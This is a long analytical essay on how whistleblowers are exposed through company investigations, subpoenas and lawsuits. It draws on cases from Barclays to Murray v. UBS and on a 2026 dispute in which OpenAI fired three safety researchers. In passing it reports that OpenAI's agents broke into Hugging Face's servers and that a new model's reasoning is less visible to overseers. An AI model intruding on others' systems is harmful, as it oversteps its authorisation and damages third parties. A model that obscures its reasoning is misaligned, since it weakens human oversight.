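In June 2016, a board member at the British bank Barclays received an anonymous letter signed "John Q. Public". The writer claimed to be a shareholder and raised personal concerns about a recently hired executive. The letter also questioned the role of Jes Staley, the bank's chief executive, in dealing with those matters at a previous employer. A second letter with similar complaints, apparently from a group of Barclays employees, arrived three days later.

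The *Final Notice* (2018) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of British banks, describes what Staley did next. On June 28 he asked the bank's security team to identify the first writer. The next day, senior colleagues advised him not to try, and he stopped. On July 8 the compliance department told him that the allegations about hiring appeared unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the bank no longer considered the letter a whistleblower's report, but did not check. Three days later he told the security team that he had clearance to resume.

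The team sent the envelope to a Barclays employee in the United States, whose contacts found the date, time, place and cost of the postage. When Staley asked for an update, the team said it was trying to get video of the purchase. It couldn't get any, and the search ended in early August without a name. If there had been a recording, the postage might have led to the sender, who had signed with a false name.

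Staley had an arguable defense. The bank's whistleblowing policy then covered employees, but the writer claimed to be a shareholder, and Staley believed that someone outside the bank had sent the letter maliciously. The PRA answered that the two letters were so similar that identifying the first writer could have exposed the second. Staley was also a subject of the complaint, so he should have stayed out of the investigation.

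The PRA and the conduct regulator, the FCA, fined Staley a combined £642,430. Each set its penalty at 10% of his relevant annual income, less a discount for settling early. They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence but had not lacked integrity. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, according to the BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*. The fines and the bonus cut came to about a quarter of the £4.6 million annual income that the PRA used to calculate its fine.

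New York's banking regulator fined the bank itself $15 million in December 2018 and gave a harsher account of Staley's conduct. The PRA had found that Staley recognized the second letter might come from an employee and so did not try to identify its writer. According to Hamblin (2019), *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant*, New York found that he had ordered a search for the writers of both letters. A member of the bank's staff had also enlisted a US postal inspector by describing the first letter as "a threat to the bank" that involved "potential criminal activity". Both accounts come from settlements, so no court decided between them. In both, several people warned Staley before the search resumed, which makes his misunderstanding harder to excuse.

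The New York fine was 500 times what Menendez received, although Halliburton had exposed its whistleblower and Barclays never found the letter writer. The fine was meant to punish and Menendez's money to compensate, but the gap also shows that a regulator can penalize a failed attempt to identify a whistleblower. The PRA set its penalty partly by considering the harm to future whistleblowers if Staley had succeeded. A whistleblower who was never identified has no loss from exposure to sue over, and would have to come forward to sue at all.

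British regulators also required Barclays to report annually, through 2020, any attempt it had made to identify an anonymous whistleblower. A company under that requirement would have to report a search even if the whistleblower never learned of it.

None of this carries over easily to AI companies in the United States. Staley answered to regulators with power over his conduct as a bank executive, and New York relied on its banking law. No American regulator has comparable power over the head of an AI company. Staley also used security staff and private contacts, whereas a company that seeks the same information by subpoena can say that it is using a court procedure and that the recipient is free to object. His conduct is more like that of an AI executive who asks the company's security team to find out who has been talking to a nonprofit, which would leave no court record.

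### Who qualifies as a whistleblower

Paul Somers, a vice president at the data center owner Digital Realty, said the company had fired him for reporting suspected securities violations to senior managers. He never told the SEC, and he missed the 180-day deadline for a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley. Instead, he sued under the Dodd-Frank Act, which allows more time and offers double back pay.

In Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. The Court relied on the text of the act, which defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a securities violation. A person who tells only a supervisor, a journalist or a nonprofit is therefore not covered. The Court acknowledged that Sarbanes-Oxley protects some internal reports. Neither act protects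 a report made only to a nonprofit, even if it describes a clear case of securities fraud.

If a company identifies an insider from a nonprofit's files and fires them before they have contacted the SEC, a later tip therefore won't make that firing illegal under Dodd-Frank. An insider who has already gone to the SEC is better off, sometimes even if the employer doesn't know about that report. The Court explained that someone who reports both to the SEC and internally can be protected when the employer punishes only the internal report. But the disclosure that provokes the punishment must itself be one that Sarbanes-Oxley or certain other laws require or protect. A conversation with a nonprofit ordinarily isn't, so the earlier tip would not protect an insider punished only for that conversation.

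The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a public company's private contractors as well as the company's own staff. Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed mutual funds. The funds were public companies but had no employees, so anyone who noticed a fraud on their investors would probably work for another company. The vote was 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Lawson v. FMR LLC*. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, worried that the ruling would cover household employees of people who worked for public companies.

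The majority left the outer limits undecided. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs and the government had suggested requiring that the contract last a significant time and that the report relate to the contractor's work for the public company. Lawson won the right to sue, but a jury later rejected her claims.

*Lawson* could matter to people who test AI models. SB 53 leaves out contractors, but a researcher at an outside firm that tests Anthropic's models under a long-term contract could rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, because Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026. If the researcher found that Anthropic had misled shareholders about the results, reported this to the SEC and lost their job, *Lawson* would support a claim against the testing firm. It would not help a researcher who told only an advocacy group, because the decision extended protection to more workers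 without adding to the list of protected recipients.

### Murray v. UBS and proof of motive

Trevor Murray wrote research for clients of the Swiss bank UBS on bonds backed by commercial mortgages, and had to certify that his reports expressed his own views. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to make the reports more favorable to the bank's business. UBS fired him in early 2012 and said it was cutting costs. In 2017 a jury sided with Murray.

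The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, threw out the verdict in 2022 because the jury did not have to find that UBS acted with retaliatory intent. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. An employee who sues under Sarbanes-Oxley must show that the protected report contributed to the employer's decision, but not that the employer was hostile. As under SB 53, the employer can still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without the report. The Supreme Court thus confirmed what the Fifth Circuit had said ten years earlier about Halliburton's good intentions.

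Murray did not get his money. According to the ABA Banking Journal, the Supreme Court left unresolved UBS's second objection, which concerned the jury instructions. The trial judge had told jurors that a report is a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire Murray. UBS argued, in the Second Circuit's summary, that this wording let jurors consider whether whistleblowing tends to get people fired, instead of whether it had helped get Murray fired.

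In February 2025 a divided panel agreed, writing that a contributing factor "must actually cause or help cause the termination decision" (Claims Journal, 2025). UBS no longer had to pay the $903,300 verdict or $1.77 million for Murray's legal bills, and the case went back to the trial judge. Murray asked the Supreme Court to review the case again, but it refused on November 24, 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*).

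Murray lost his verdict in New York over almost exactly the same wording that the Fifth Circuit used to decide for Menendez in Texas. UBS (2025) told the Supreme Court that the proper test was whether the report had "a share in bringing about" the employer's action, a phrase from the Court's 2024 opinion. In many cases the two tests will lead to the same result, since a jury that believes the employee will usually find that the report made a real difference. But in Murray's case, a difference of a few words was enough to undo the result of a trial held eight years earlier.

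*Murray* removes one obstacle for an AI insider who has made a protected report, because a company can't defeat the claim just by showing that its lawyers bore the insider no ill will. But the company can still argue that it would have issued a subpoena anyway, which makes the subpoena difficult to challenge. It has a good defense if it would have demanded the nonprofit's records about an investor's funding even if no insider had spoken to the SEC. A demand for messages unrelated to the funding would be harder to defend on that ground.

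The case doesn't affect an insider who spoke only to a nonprofit. A court asks whether a protected report contributed to the employer's action, and this insider hasn't made one. The company could admit that it acted because of the conversation with the nonprofit and still not have violated Sarbanes-Oxley.

### Confidential witnesses in securities lawsuits

Investors who sue a company for fraud often need insiders too. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, their complaint must give detailed facts, including some that strongly suggest the defendants knew their statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. The act also generally halts discovery while a judge considers whether to dismiss the case, so the investors have to find inside information before they can demand any documents. Their lawyers usually hire an investigator to call former employees,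 whom the complaint then cites under labels such as "Confidential Witness 1".

In Novak v. Kasaks (2000), the Second Circuit held that a complaint need not name a confidential witness if it describes them well enough to show that someone in their position would probably have the information. The Ninth Circuit took the same approach in In re Daou Systems (2005), where the complaint gave the witnesses' jobs and responsibilities. Such a complaint omits the witness's name but includes the kind of details that identified the engineer in the privilege log.

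If the complaint survives, discovery begins and the defendants usually ask for the names. The investors must already list the people whose information they may use, but the list can be long, and they need not say who on it spoke to their investigator. Suppose it has 100 names, eight of them confidential witnesses. Under federal rules, each side can normally take ten depositions. If the defendants chose ten people at random, they would on average depose fewer than one of the eight.

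The investors' main objection is that the names are work product, material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit and can usually keep from the other side. A federal court in Southern California accepted this objection in In re MTI Technology Corp. Securities Litigation II (2002). The defendants could already see who had relevant knowledge, and making the investors identify which of those people their lawyers had relied on would have revealed which witnesses the lawyers thought important.

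A federal court in New York took the opposite view in In re Marsh & McLennan (2008), a suit by investors against an insurance broker, and ordered the investors to identify their witnesses. The court reasoned that a name reveals little about a lawyer's strategy and that defendants are entitled to learn who has evidence against them. It also held that a general fear of retaliation against the witnesses was not enough to keep their names secret. Investors can't claim the informer privilege either, because it belongs to the government.

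The New York court is more persuasive on work product, because a former employee's name exists independently of the lawsuit and isn't something the lawyers created. But the witness has an interest in anonymity separate from the lawyers', and a judge should weigh it against the defendants' need for the name. A witness who still works in the same small industry, and can say so in a sworn statement that the judge reads privately, has a stronger case for anonymity than one who offers only a general worry. A judge who orders disclosure can still limit it to the defendants' outside lawyers.

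### When the source denies the story

Defendants have a good reason to want a source's name, because the source may not have said what the complaint attributes to them. In City of Livonia Employees' Retirement System v. Boeing (2013), investors accused Boeing of hiding problems with its 787 Dreamliner. A judge dismissed their first complaint. Their next one relied on an unnamed source, whom it described as a Boeing engineer with direct knowledge of failed tests on the aircraft, and the judge let it proceed.

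Boeing then questioned the man under oath. He said that he had worked for a contractor, never for Boeing, and he denied nearly everything the investigator had reported. The investors' lawyers had not spoken to him themselves before filing the complaint. The judge dismissed the case. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, affirmed the dismissal and told the trial court to consider penalizing the lawyers. A different trial judge later penalized them. Without the source's name, Boeing might have spent years fighting a claim that rested largely on one man's supposed account.

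The defendants' argument is serious because nobody else can test an anonymous account. An investigator may exaggerate, a lawyer who badly needs a fact may not check it, and a former employee may repeat office gossip as something they saw. In Higginbotham v. Baxter International (2007), the same appeals court had already said that judges should usually discount allegations from unnamed witnesses, who might have grudges, be lying or not exist.

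In City of Pontiac v. Lockheed Martin (2013), investors accused the defense contractor of misleading them about one of its divisions, again relying on former employees. When Lockheed's lawyers questioned those people under oath, several disowned statements the complaint attributed to them. Jed Rakoff, the federal judge in New York, heard from witnesses and the investors' investigator. He concluded that the investigator had probably led some of them to present guesses as facts, but that some had later felt pressure to deny things they had said. He let the case continue, and Lockheed settled for $19.5 million.

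A denial after exposure is therefore not always more reliable than the original account. The former employee may depend on the company for a reference or have signed a confidentiality agreement, and may now be facing its lawyers. Disclosure lets a defendant test the source's story but also gives the source a reason to change it. The source in the Boeing case denied facts that could be checked against other records, such as who employed him, but a judge may have no such records when two people remember a phone call differently.

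A company being sued over a source's account has a much stronger claim to learn the source's name than the company in the main example. The investors' complaint against Boeing could not have gone ahead without its source. The former investor's lawsuit against the AI company does not depend on the engineer, whose account of the safety tests appears only in the advocacy group's campaign. If the company thinks the campaign is wrong, it can correct it by publishing its testing schedule.

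That would change if the investor's lawyers added the campaign report's account of the tests to their complaint. The engineer had agreed to help an advocacy group, but would become the source for a claim in court without having spoken to the lawyers who made it. The company could then fairly argue that it needed to know whether the engineer had attended the meeting and whether the group had reported the engineer's words accurately. Letting the engineer check a draft of the report would reduce the risk of a mistake, but it would add another message to the group's files.

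## Company investigations and lawsuits by or against the insider

A company can sometimes learn whom an insider has been talking to without subpoenaing an outsider. It can investigate its own staff, as OpenAI did before it fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026. It can also sue the insider, which lets its lawyers demand the insider's messages and take testimony under oath. The company's lawyers have the same powers if the insider sues the company.

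### The search of three researchers' phones

On September 1, 2026, the news site The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improves performance but makes its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI suspected a leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which retells a *Wall Street Journal* report. That month, security staff met with Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang and asked for access to their personal phones, including their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI reportedly found that some of them had been writing to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, with disappearing messages turned on.

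That setting deletes the messages, but the phone can still show who the contact is and that the timer is on. So OpenAI could learn about the conversations without reading them, and the researchers could no longer produce the deleted messages to show that the conversations were harmless.

The *Journal* first reported the firings on October 1, and Free Press Journal dates the firings to the same day. Korbak wrote on October 8 that the dismissal meeting had taken place "last week". OpenAI used the same words the next day, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Both statements fit October 1 or the few days before it. The account of the phone searches came out later that month.

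At least one of the three had a job that included talking to outsiders. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, to audit the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. Balesni worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the attack. Huo reported that OpenAI had let researchers from both METR and Redwood examine internal records about the attack.

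The three said they were given different reasons for their dismissal. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI blamed how Korbak had communicated with METR and that the company put nothing in writing. Balesni said the exit call was about "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her that access for recruiting and that IT had not acted on her request to remove it. She also said she had opened a sensitive email by accident and promptly told the executive about it.

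All three deny leaking to The Information or sharing confidential information outside the company. In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees on October 8, they wrote that Balesni had kept managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

OpenAI answered that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, but did not directly answer when asked which policies the three had broken. In an internal memo, a research leader praised their safety work and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company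 also said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

OpenAI has not published what it found, so it is hard to say who is right. It had good reason to investigate if it believed that someone had leaked the design of its newest model, but a disappearing-message timer is weak evidence of a leak, since people also use it to keep ordinary conversations private. All three had posted on X in September about safety concerns or about slowing AI development, which makes the timing look suspicious. But in July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown, so holding such opinions doesn't by itself explain why OpenAI chose these three.

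OpenAI had been in a similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said the document was a harmless brainstorming paper, shared with three outside researchers.

### When an employer may look at a personal phone

California restricts these searches but makes an exception that suits a leak investigation. Section 980 of the state's Labor Code generally bars employers from asking employees to disclose personal social media, which it defines to include text and instant messages. An employer may ask for messages that it reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of employee misconduct, if it uses them only for that investigation or a related proceeding.

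OpenAI could argue that a suspected leak fits the exception. An employee could answer that the company had no reason to suspect them in particular, or that it asked for far more than the suspected leak justified. The section forbids punishing someone for refusing an improper request, but the employee has to decide on the spot whether the request is improper, probably without a lawyer. Anyone who unlocks the phone also exposes other people. Greenblatt did not work for OpenAI, and the press has now named him as the other party to the chats.

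Employees have even less protection when they use the company's equipment. In Tides v. Boeing (2011), two Boeing auditors spoke to a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. Boeing traced the contact through their work computers and email and fired them. The Ninth Circuit held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not protect them, because the act lists who may receive a protected report and the press is not on the list.

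### Whether SB 53 covers talking to an outside researcher

SB 53 has the same limitation. It protects disclosures only to public authorities and people inside the company, so a conversation with Greenblatt would not be protected even if it concerned a catastrophic risk. A conversation with METR probably would not be protected either. OpenAI had invited METR to look for safety failures, but METR's staff do not work for OpenAI and have no authority over its employees.

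The researchers would do better to rely on what they told people at OpenAI. Suppose Balesni had warned a manager that the new design would make dangerous behavior impossible to detect, and had reasonable cause to believe the design created a catastrophic risk or broke OpenAI's published safety framework. That warning could be protected. If the warning contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired Balesni anyway for mishandling information, and to do that it would have to give a court the details it has kept from the public. Wang, a program manager on the safety team, might first have to show that her duties made her a covered employee.

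Two other OpenAI employees may have a clearer claim to protection because they took their concerns to executives, who, unlike METR or Greenblatt, are among the recipients SB 53 covers. Months before the Hugging Face attack, they warned that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the release on schedule. Twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, described the exchange in an October 29 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing *The New York Times*.

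The lawmakers called the fired researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers set a November 13 deadline for answers to 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. Complete answers to some of these questions could expose outside contacts and former employees who have so far stayed out of the news.

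A letter from individual members of Congress, unlike a committee subpoena, does not oblige a company to answer. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. None of the three researchers is publicly known to have sued or filed a formal complaint.

### When the company sues

Once the company knows the name of the engineer who told an advocacy group about the shortened safety tests, it can sue the engineer for breaching the confidentiality agreement, misusing trade secrets, or both.

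A trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue over trade secrets in federal court. A judge can order the defendant to stop disclosing the information and award damages, plus up to twice that amount if the defendant acted willfully and maliciously. A contract claim can be simpler for the company, because an agreement may cover confidential information that isn't valuable enough to count as a trade secret.

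The company may value the lawsuit more for the discovery than for the money. The engineer would now be a party, so the company could demand every message about its models and ask at a deposition who else had talked to the group. This could expose several other insiders. The company could fairly say that it needs to know how far its secrets have spread.

California gives the engineer some help in state court. A company must identify its trade secret with reasonable particularity before it can get discovery about it, so it cannot sue and then use discovery to work out what the engineer gave away. The Ninth Circuit held in Quintara Biosciences v. Ruifeng Biztech (2025) that the federal act has no such requirement. The state's anti-SLAPP law could cost the engineer money in a suit over a subpoena, but it is useful here. The engineer could file a motion to strike, arguing that the company is suing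 over speech on a public issue, and the filing normally halts discovery in state court until the judge rules. But the company can defeat the motion by showing that its claim has some merit, and the law does not apply to federal trade-secret claims.

Companies also have reasons not to sue. The engineer could demand the company's testing records in return, and a public lawsuit would draw attention to the story.

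### Immunity for confidential reports

The 2016 act also protects whistleblowers from liability under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include a trade secret in a sealed court filing. Someone who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case under similar conditions.

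The immunity covers contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements with employees and contractors. An employer that fails to notify someone cannot collect the extra damages or its legal fees from that person.

The engineer's messages to the advocacy group probably fall outside the immunity, because the group is neither an official nor a lawyer. Two arguments support a wider reading. The act covers disclosure to an official "directly or indirectly", so an insider who gave a group documents to pass on to a regulator might qualify. It also refers to "an attorney" without requiring that the attorney represent the insider, so a message to a lawyer on the group's staff might count too. But either disclosure would have to be confidential and made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation, whereas the engineer was helping with a public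 campaign.

The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly either. In Unum Group v. Loftus (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents from its office and given them to his lawyer. The employee claimed immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the court did not yet have the facts to establish his purpose. An insider who meets every condition may still have to go through discovery to prove it.

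It also applies only to trade-secret law. A company could sue for breach of contract over the same disclosure, and the insider would then need another defense.

### Erhart and the documents an insider takes

Charles Matthew Erhart was an internal auditor at BofI, an online bank in San Diego. He came to believe that the bank was breaking the law, copied documents and reported the bank to federal regulators. In October 2015 he sued the bank for retaliation. The bank sued him within days, accusing him among other things of breaking his confidentiality agreement.

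Erhart answered that whistleblower law protected what he had done. In Erhart v. BofI Holding (2017), the federal judge Cynthia Bashant refused to throw out that defense before trial. She reasoned that a bank cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop an employee from reporting suspected violations to the government. Whether the law protected taking documents was a harder question, and the answer depended on whether the documents were reasonably connected to what he reported. Erhart said he had chosen files related to his allegations and had feared the bank might destroy evidence. A jury awarded him $1.5 million in 2022, more than six years after he sued.

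An employee who takes too much company data can lose this defense. Mary Cafasso, who worked for a subsidiary of the defense contractor General Dynamics, copied almost 11 gigabytes to support a fraud claim on the government's behalf. In Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld the company's victory on its contract claim, calling her copying "vast and indiscriminate appropriation". The court left open whether a more selective employee could win.

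The advocacy group's campaign report quoted a planning document. If the engineer copied only that document and sent it to California's attorney general, Erhart would support a defense. Sending it to the group would be harder to justify, because Erhart relies on the public interest in reports reaching the government. An engineer who describes a meeting from memory avoids the dispute over documents, though the confidentiality agreement may also cover the conversation.

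### When the insider sues

An insider who believes that a company fired them for raising concerns may have to sue to get compensation, and the company can then demand the insider's own files in discovery. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued the company in California state court in 2026. *Inside the legal loophole that lets tech giants silence safety whistleblowers*, a post by the encrypted email company Beeble, describes Kim's complaint, which gives only his side. Kim says xAI fired him for repeatedly warning about the safety of its chatbot, Grok, which had compared itself to Adolf Hitler. He blames his former supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, and alleges that Musk told the team to follow the law and Ba ignored the instruction. He also alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid safety testing that European rules required.

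Kim relies partly on section 1102.5, which protects reports of suspected violations of law, so he has to tie his safety concerns to existing statutes. He cites laws on consumer protection, internet regulation and explosives. He apparently included explosives because he feared that Grok could help people spread information about weapons of mass destruction.

If Kim shows that his reports contributed to the firing, xAI must prove that it would have fired him anyway. That burden helps Kim, but it also gives xAI a reason to go through his record. xAI can ask for his messages about Grok's safety, including any to colleagues who shared his worries or to people outside the company. Kim needs broad discovery too, since the best evidence about Ba's motives is probably in xAI's messages.

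A company may also find misconduct in those files that it didn't know about when it fired the person. In McKennon v. Nashville Banner (1995), Christine McKennon sued a newspaper for age discrimination after it fired her. At her deposition she admitted that she had copied confidential financial documents in her last year there. The Supreme Court held that this did not defeat her claim, because the newspaper could not have fired her for something it didn't know about. But the Court also held that if a company can show it would have fired an employee for the misconduct alone, the employee generally cannot get the job back, and back pay stops on the day the company found out.

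Something an insider has kept secret may therefore make a sound retaliation claim worth much less. If the company had fired the engineer for reporting to a manager, and then found months of the engineer's messages to an advocacy group, it could argue that it would have fired the engineer for those messages anyway.

Deleting the messages would make things worse. Someone who expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, which includes turning off disappearing messages. Under the federal rules, if a judge finds that a party destroyed messages to keep them from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume the messages were unfavorable to that party, or even decide the case against it.

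### Rivera and questions that frighten other people

Courts can keep a company from using discovery to scare off claims. In Rivera v. NIBCO (2004), 23 immigrant women from Latin America and Southeast Asia sued NIBCO for discrimination. They had worked at its factory in Fresno, California, and the company dismissed them after they failed job tests given in English. When the company's lawyer asked Martha Rivera at her deposition where she was born, her lawyer objected and asked for a protective order against questions about immigration status.

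The trial court granted the order and the Ninth Circuit upheld it. Immigration status had no bearing on whether the tests were discriminatory, and workers would be afraid to sue if they had to answer such questions. This was true even of legal residents, who might worry about exposing relatives. The company argued that an answer might reveal a reason to limit damages, as in McKennon. The Ninth Circuit replied that the Supreme Court had not invited employers to search for such evidence through discovery.

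An AI insider could use the same reasoning to protect other people. Suppose the engineer sues over a firing, and the company asks for the names of everyone there who has ever spoken to the advocacy group. Those names have little bearing on why it fired the engineer, and employees who expected such questions would be less willing to talk. Rivera would do much less to protect the engineer's own messages about the safety tests, because those messages may be central evidence in a retaliation case. The decision also upheld a trial judge's discretionary ruling, so another judge could weigh the same interests and allow the questions.

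### Suing under a pseudonym

Federal rules require a complaint to name the parties, but judges can make exceptions. The Ninth Circuit explained when in Does I thru XXIII v. Advanced Textile Corp. (2000), a suit by garment workers on Saipan over unpaid overtime. Most had come from China, and they feared that their employers would have them deported and that the Chinese authorities might punish them. The court let them proceed anonymously at that stage. A judge has to weigh the plaintiff's need for anonymity against any unfairness to the defendant and the public's interest in open courts. That need depends on how severe the threatened harm is, whether the fear is reasonable and how vulnerable the plaintiff is.

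A well-paid researcher who fears for their career will have difficulty meeting this test. In a 1979 case from Texas, the Fifth Circuit refused anonymity to women lawyers who were accusing law firms of sex discrimination and feared that other firms would not hire them. AI insiders have much the same worry because they work in a small industry where employers know one another.

Suing under a pseudonym, if the court allows it, can keep a fired insider's name from future employers and the press. It cannot hide the name from the company, which has to know who is suing in order to answer the claim.

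### Government subpoenas for internal complaints

Officials investigating an AI company can also expose the people who warned about its products. After the Hugging Face attack, Alabama's attorney general opened a consumer-protection investigation and, in August 2026, sent OpenAI the *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007*. In it, the attorney general asks OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who has "raised any concern or complaint" about the safety or security of any model testing (request 8), and to provide all the related documents (request 9).

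The requests are very broad. They have no start date and are not limited to the July attack. "Identify" means giving each person's name, home or business address, telephone number and email. The instructions also forbid masking anything in a document except privileged material.

Alabama has an obvious reason to ask, since the people who warned about the tests may be its best witnesses. But to comply in full, OpenAI would have to search its files and compile a list of its internal critics, which it may never have had. The employees didn't choose to go to the state and may not know about the request. Private litigants often ask companies for whatever they have already given the government, so those litigants could get the list too. The informer privilege might not help the state withhold it, because these people complained to their employer rather than to law enforcement.

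Alabama could have asked for the complaints with the names removed, then sought the identities of the few people it needed to interview. Under the current request, an employee who used OpenAI's anonymous Integrity Line would be harder for the company to list, because it would have the complaint but not the name.

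## Evidence on whether the risk of exposure silences insiders

People in other industries report wrongdoing more often when retaliation would hurt them less, and some AI staff say they keep quiet to protect their careers. But nobody appears to have measured whether subpoenas like OpenAI's make AI insiders less willing to talk.

To show that discovery silences insiders, one has to establish that insiders fear exposure, that this fear keeps some of them from reporting, and that subpoenas increase that fear. Judges may also ask for evidence. In Marsh & McLennan, a general fear of retaliation was not enough to keep witnesses' names secret.

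### How much AI staff fear exposure

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear that the industry would blacklist them and 40% cited fear of losing equity. Without knowing how the agency recruited respondents, we can't treat the 82% as a reliable estimate for the whole industry, because unhappy employees may be more willing to answer such a survey. The question also concerned meetings, where everyone can see who is speaking, so someone who stays silent there might still talk to an advocacy group in confidence.

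Some insiders were wary before OpenAI's subpoenas became public. AIWI interviewed current and former staff of leading AI companies for its 2025 campaign post, *Call on AI Companies*, and found that many did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting channels. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI was campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and it does not say how many people it interviewed or how it found them. The interviews therefore show that some insiders have these fears, but not how many.

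The distrust is understandable. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, which could cost them large future payouts, and its internal reports go through the legal team that would defend the company in a dispute.

AIWI has also designed a survey with Coventry University to ask employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta what stops people from speaking up. AIWI recruits through what it calls "verified entry points", so that how someone reaches the survey gives a first indication of whether they work for one of these companies, and it includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI plans to publish a report but does not appear to have released any results.

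Even a well-run survey of this kind will tend to miss the people most afraid of exposure, because they are the least likely to fill it in. A cautious insider might also notice that AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but says elsewhere that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, to catch impostors.

The best figures on trust in anonymous channels come from outside AI. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) cites Leonelli's earlier survey of almost 4,000 employees, in which 59% believed they would be identified even if they reported anonymously, and 28% had seen or experienced a whistleblower losing their anonymity. Many people can learn of a single exposure, as when Halliburton's email about Anthony Menendez went to 15 people, so a few cases may frighten many more employees.

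### Whether the cost of retaliation keeps people quiet

People may say they are afraid and report anyway, so it helps to look at what they do. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator after large increases in unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less costly. Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests that many of the additional complaints had substance.

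The increase in complaints was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, as measured by weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. This makes fear of retaliation a convincing explanation, because complaints should have risen at well-run firms too if higher benefits had encouraged them for some unrelated reason.

The result is good evidence that people report more when retaliation would harm them less, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be at an AI company. Unemployment benefits are trivial compared with the pay of a typical Anthropic engineer, who has more reason to worry about equity and reputation. The engineer in the example had also left the company before talking to the advocacy group.

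Financial rewards can offset some of the risks of coming forward. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied more than 5,000 lawsuits filed between 1994 and 2012 under the False Claims Act, which lets people sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the money recovered. Decisions by some regional appeals courts increased the likely rewards, and trial courts bound by those decisions received 6.9% more lawsuits as a result. The Justice Department also spent 36.5% longer investigating the average allegation, and a larger share of cases settled, so the higher rewards do not seem to have attracted mainly baseless claims.

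The same researchers then traced what happened to as many as 1,168 of the whistleblowers. The findings are especially relevant to unmasking because the names came from court records, so these people had already lost any anonymity they had. According to the whistleblowers' own lawsuits, employers fired more than a third of them and harassed about 16%. Only 21% of cases involved no retaliation.

The longer-term results were less bleak. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, the average person found a new job in about a year, and 52% moved to an equal or better job. But 35% changed industry. An AI safety researcher might have a harder time finding new work, because only a few companies build the most advanced models.

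One, five and ten years after they sued, the whistleblowers earned $5,500 to $6,500 a year less than colleagues of similar age in similar jobs. Dey and colleagues estimated each person's income from the median for their neighborhood, so a whistleblower who took a large pay cut but did not move house would seem to have lost nothing. The expected reward was about $140,000, more than 21 times the larger annual loss. The engineer would get no reward for talking to an advocacy group and so would bear the whole loss.

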